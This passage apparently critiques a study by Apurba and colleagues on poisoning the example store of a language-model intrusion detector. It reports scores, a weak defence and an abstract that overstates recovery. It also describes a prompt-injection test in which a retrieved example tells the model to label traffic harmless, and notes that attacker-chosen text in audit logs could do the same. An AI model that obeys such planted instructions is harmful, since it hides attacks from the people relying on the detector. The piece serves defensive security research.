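| 10% | 0.225 | 0.216 |
| 20% | 0.201 | 0.186 |
| 30% | 0.167 | 0.154 |

At 30% poisoning, the defence made the detector perform slightly worse. The detector kept 57% of its clean performance with the defence, which the paper's abstract describes as a recovery, and 62% without it. Apurba and colleagues acknowledge that moving suspicious examples down the ranking can also displace useful ones. The detector was also weak to begin with. On the same flows, an ordinary boosted-tree classifier scored 0.678.

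One or two poisoned examples had no effect on the score. The researchers attribute this to the clean examples that the language model sees alongside a poisoned one. However, the score is an average over 499 flows, so it would barely change if poisoning aimed at a single target succeeded. Five mislabelled near-copies of one attack might make up all five examples the model sees whenever that attack occurs, however large the store is, but the experiment did not test this.

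Apurba and colleagues separately tested prompt injection, in which a retrieved example contains text that instructs the language model to call the traffic harmless. This attack manipulates the model while it is in use and doesn't require changing any labels. The instruction changed between 0.6% and 2.4% of verdicts when the model was also given four clean examples, but between 35% and 55% when it was given only the altered one. Audit logs may be open to the same attack if a language model reads them, because outsiders can choose some of the text in them, such as the name a program gives when it connects.
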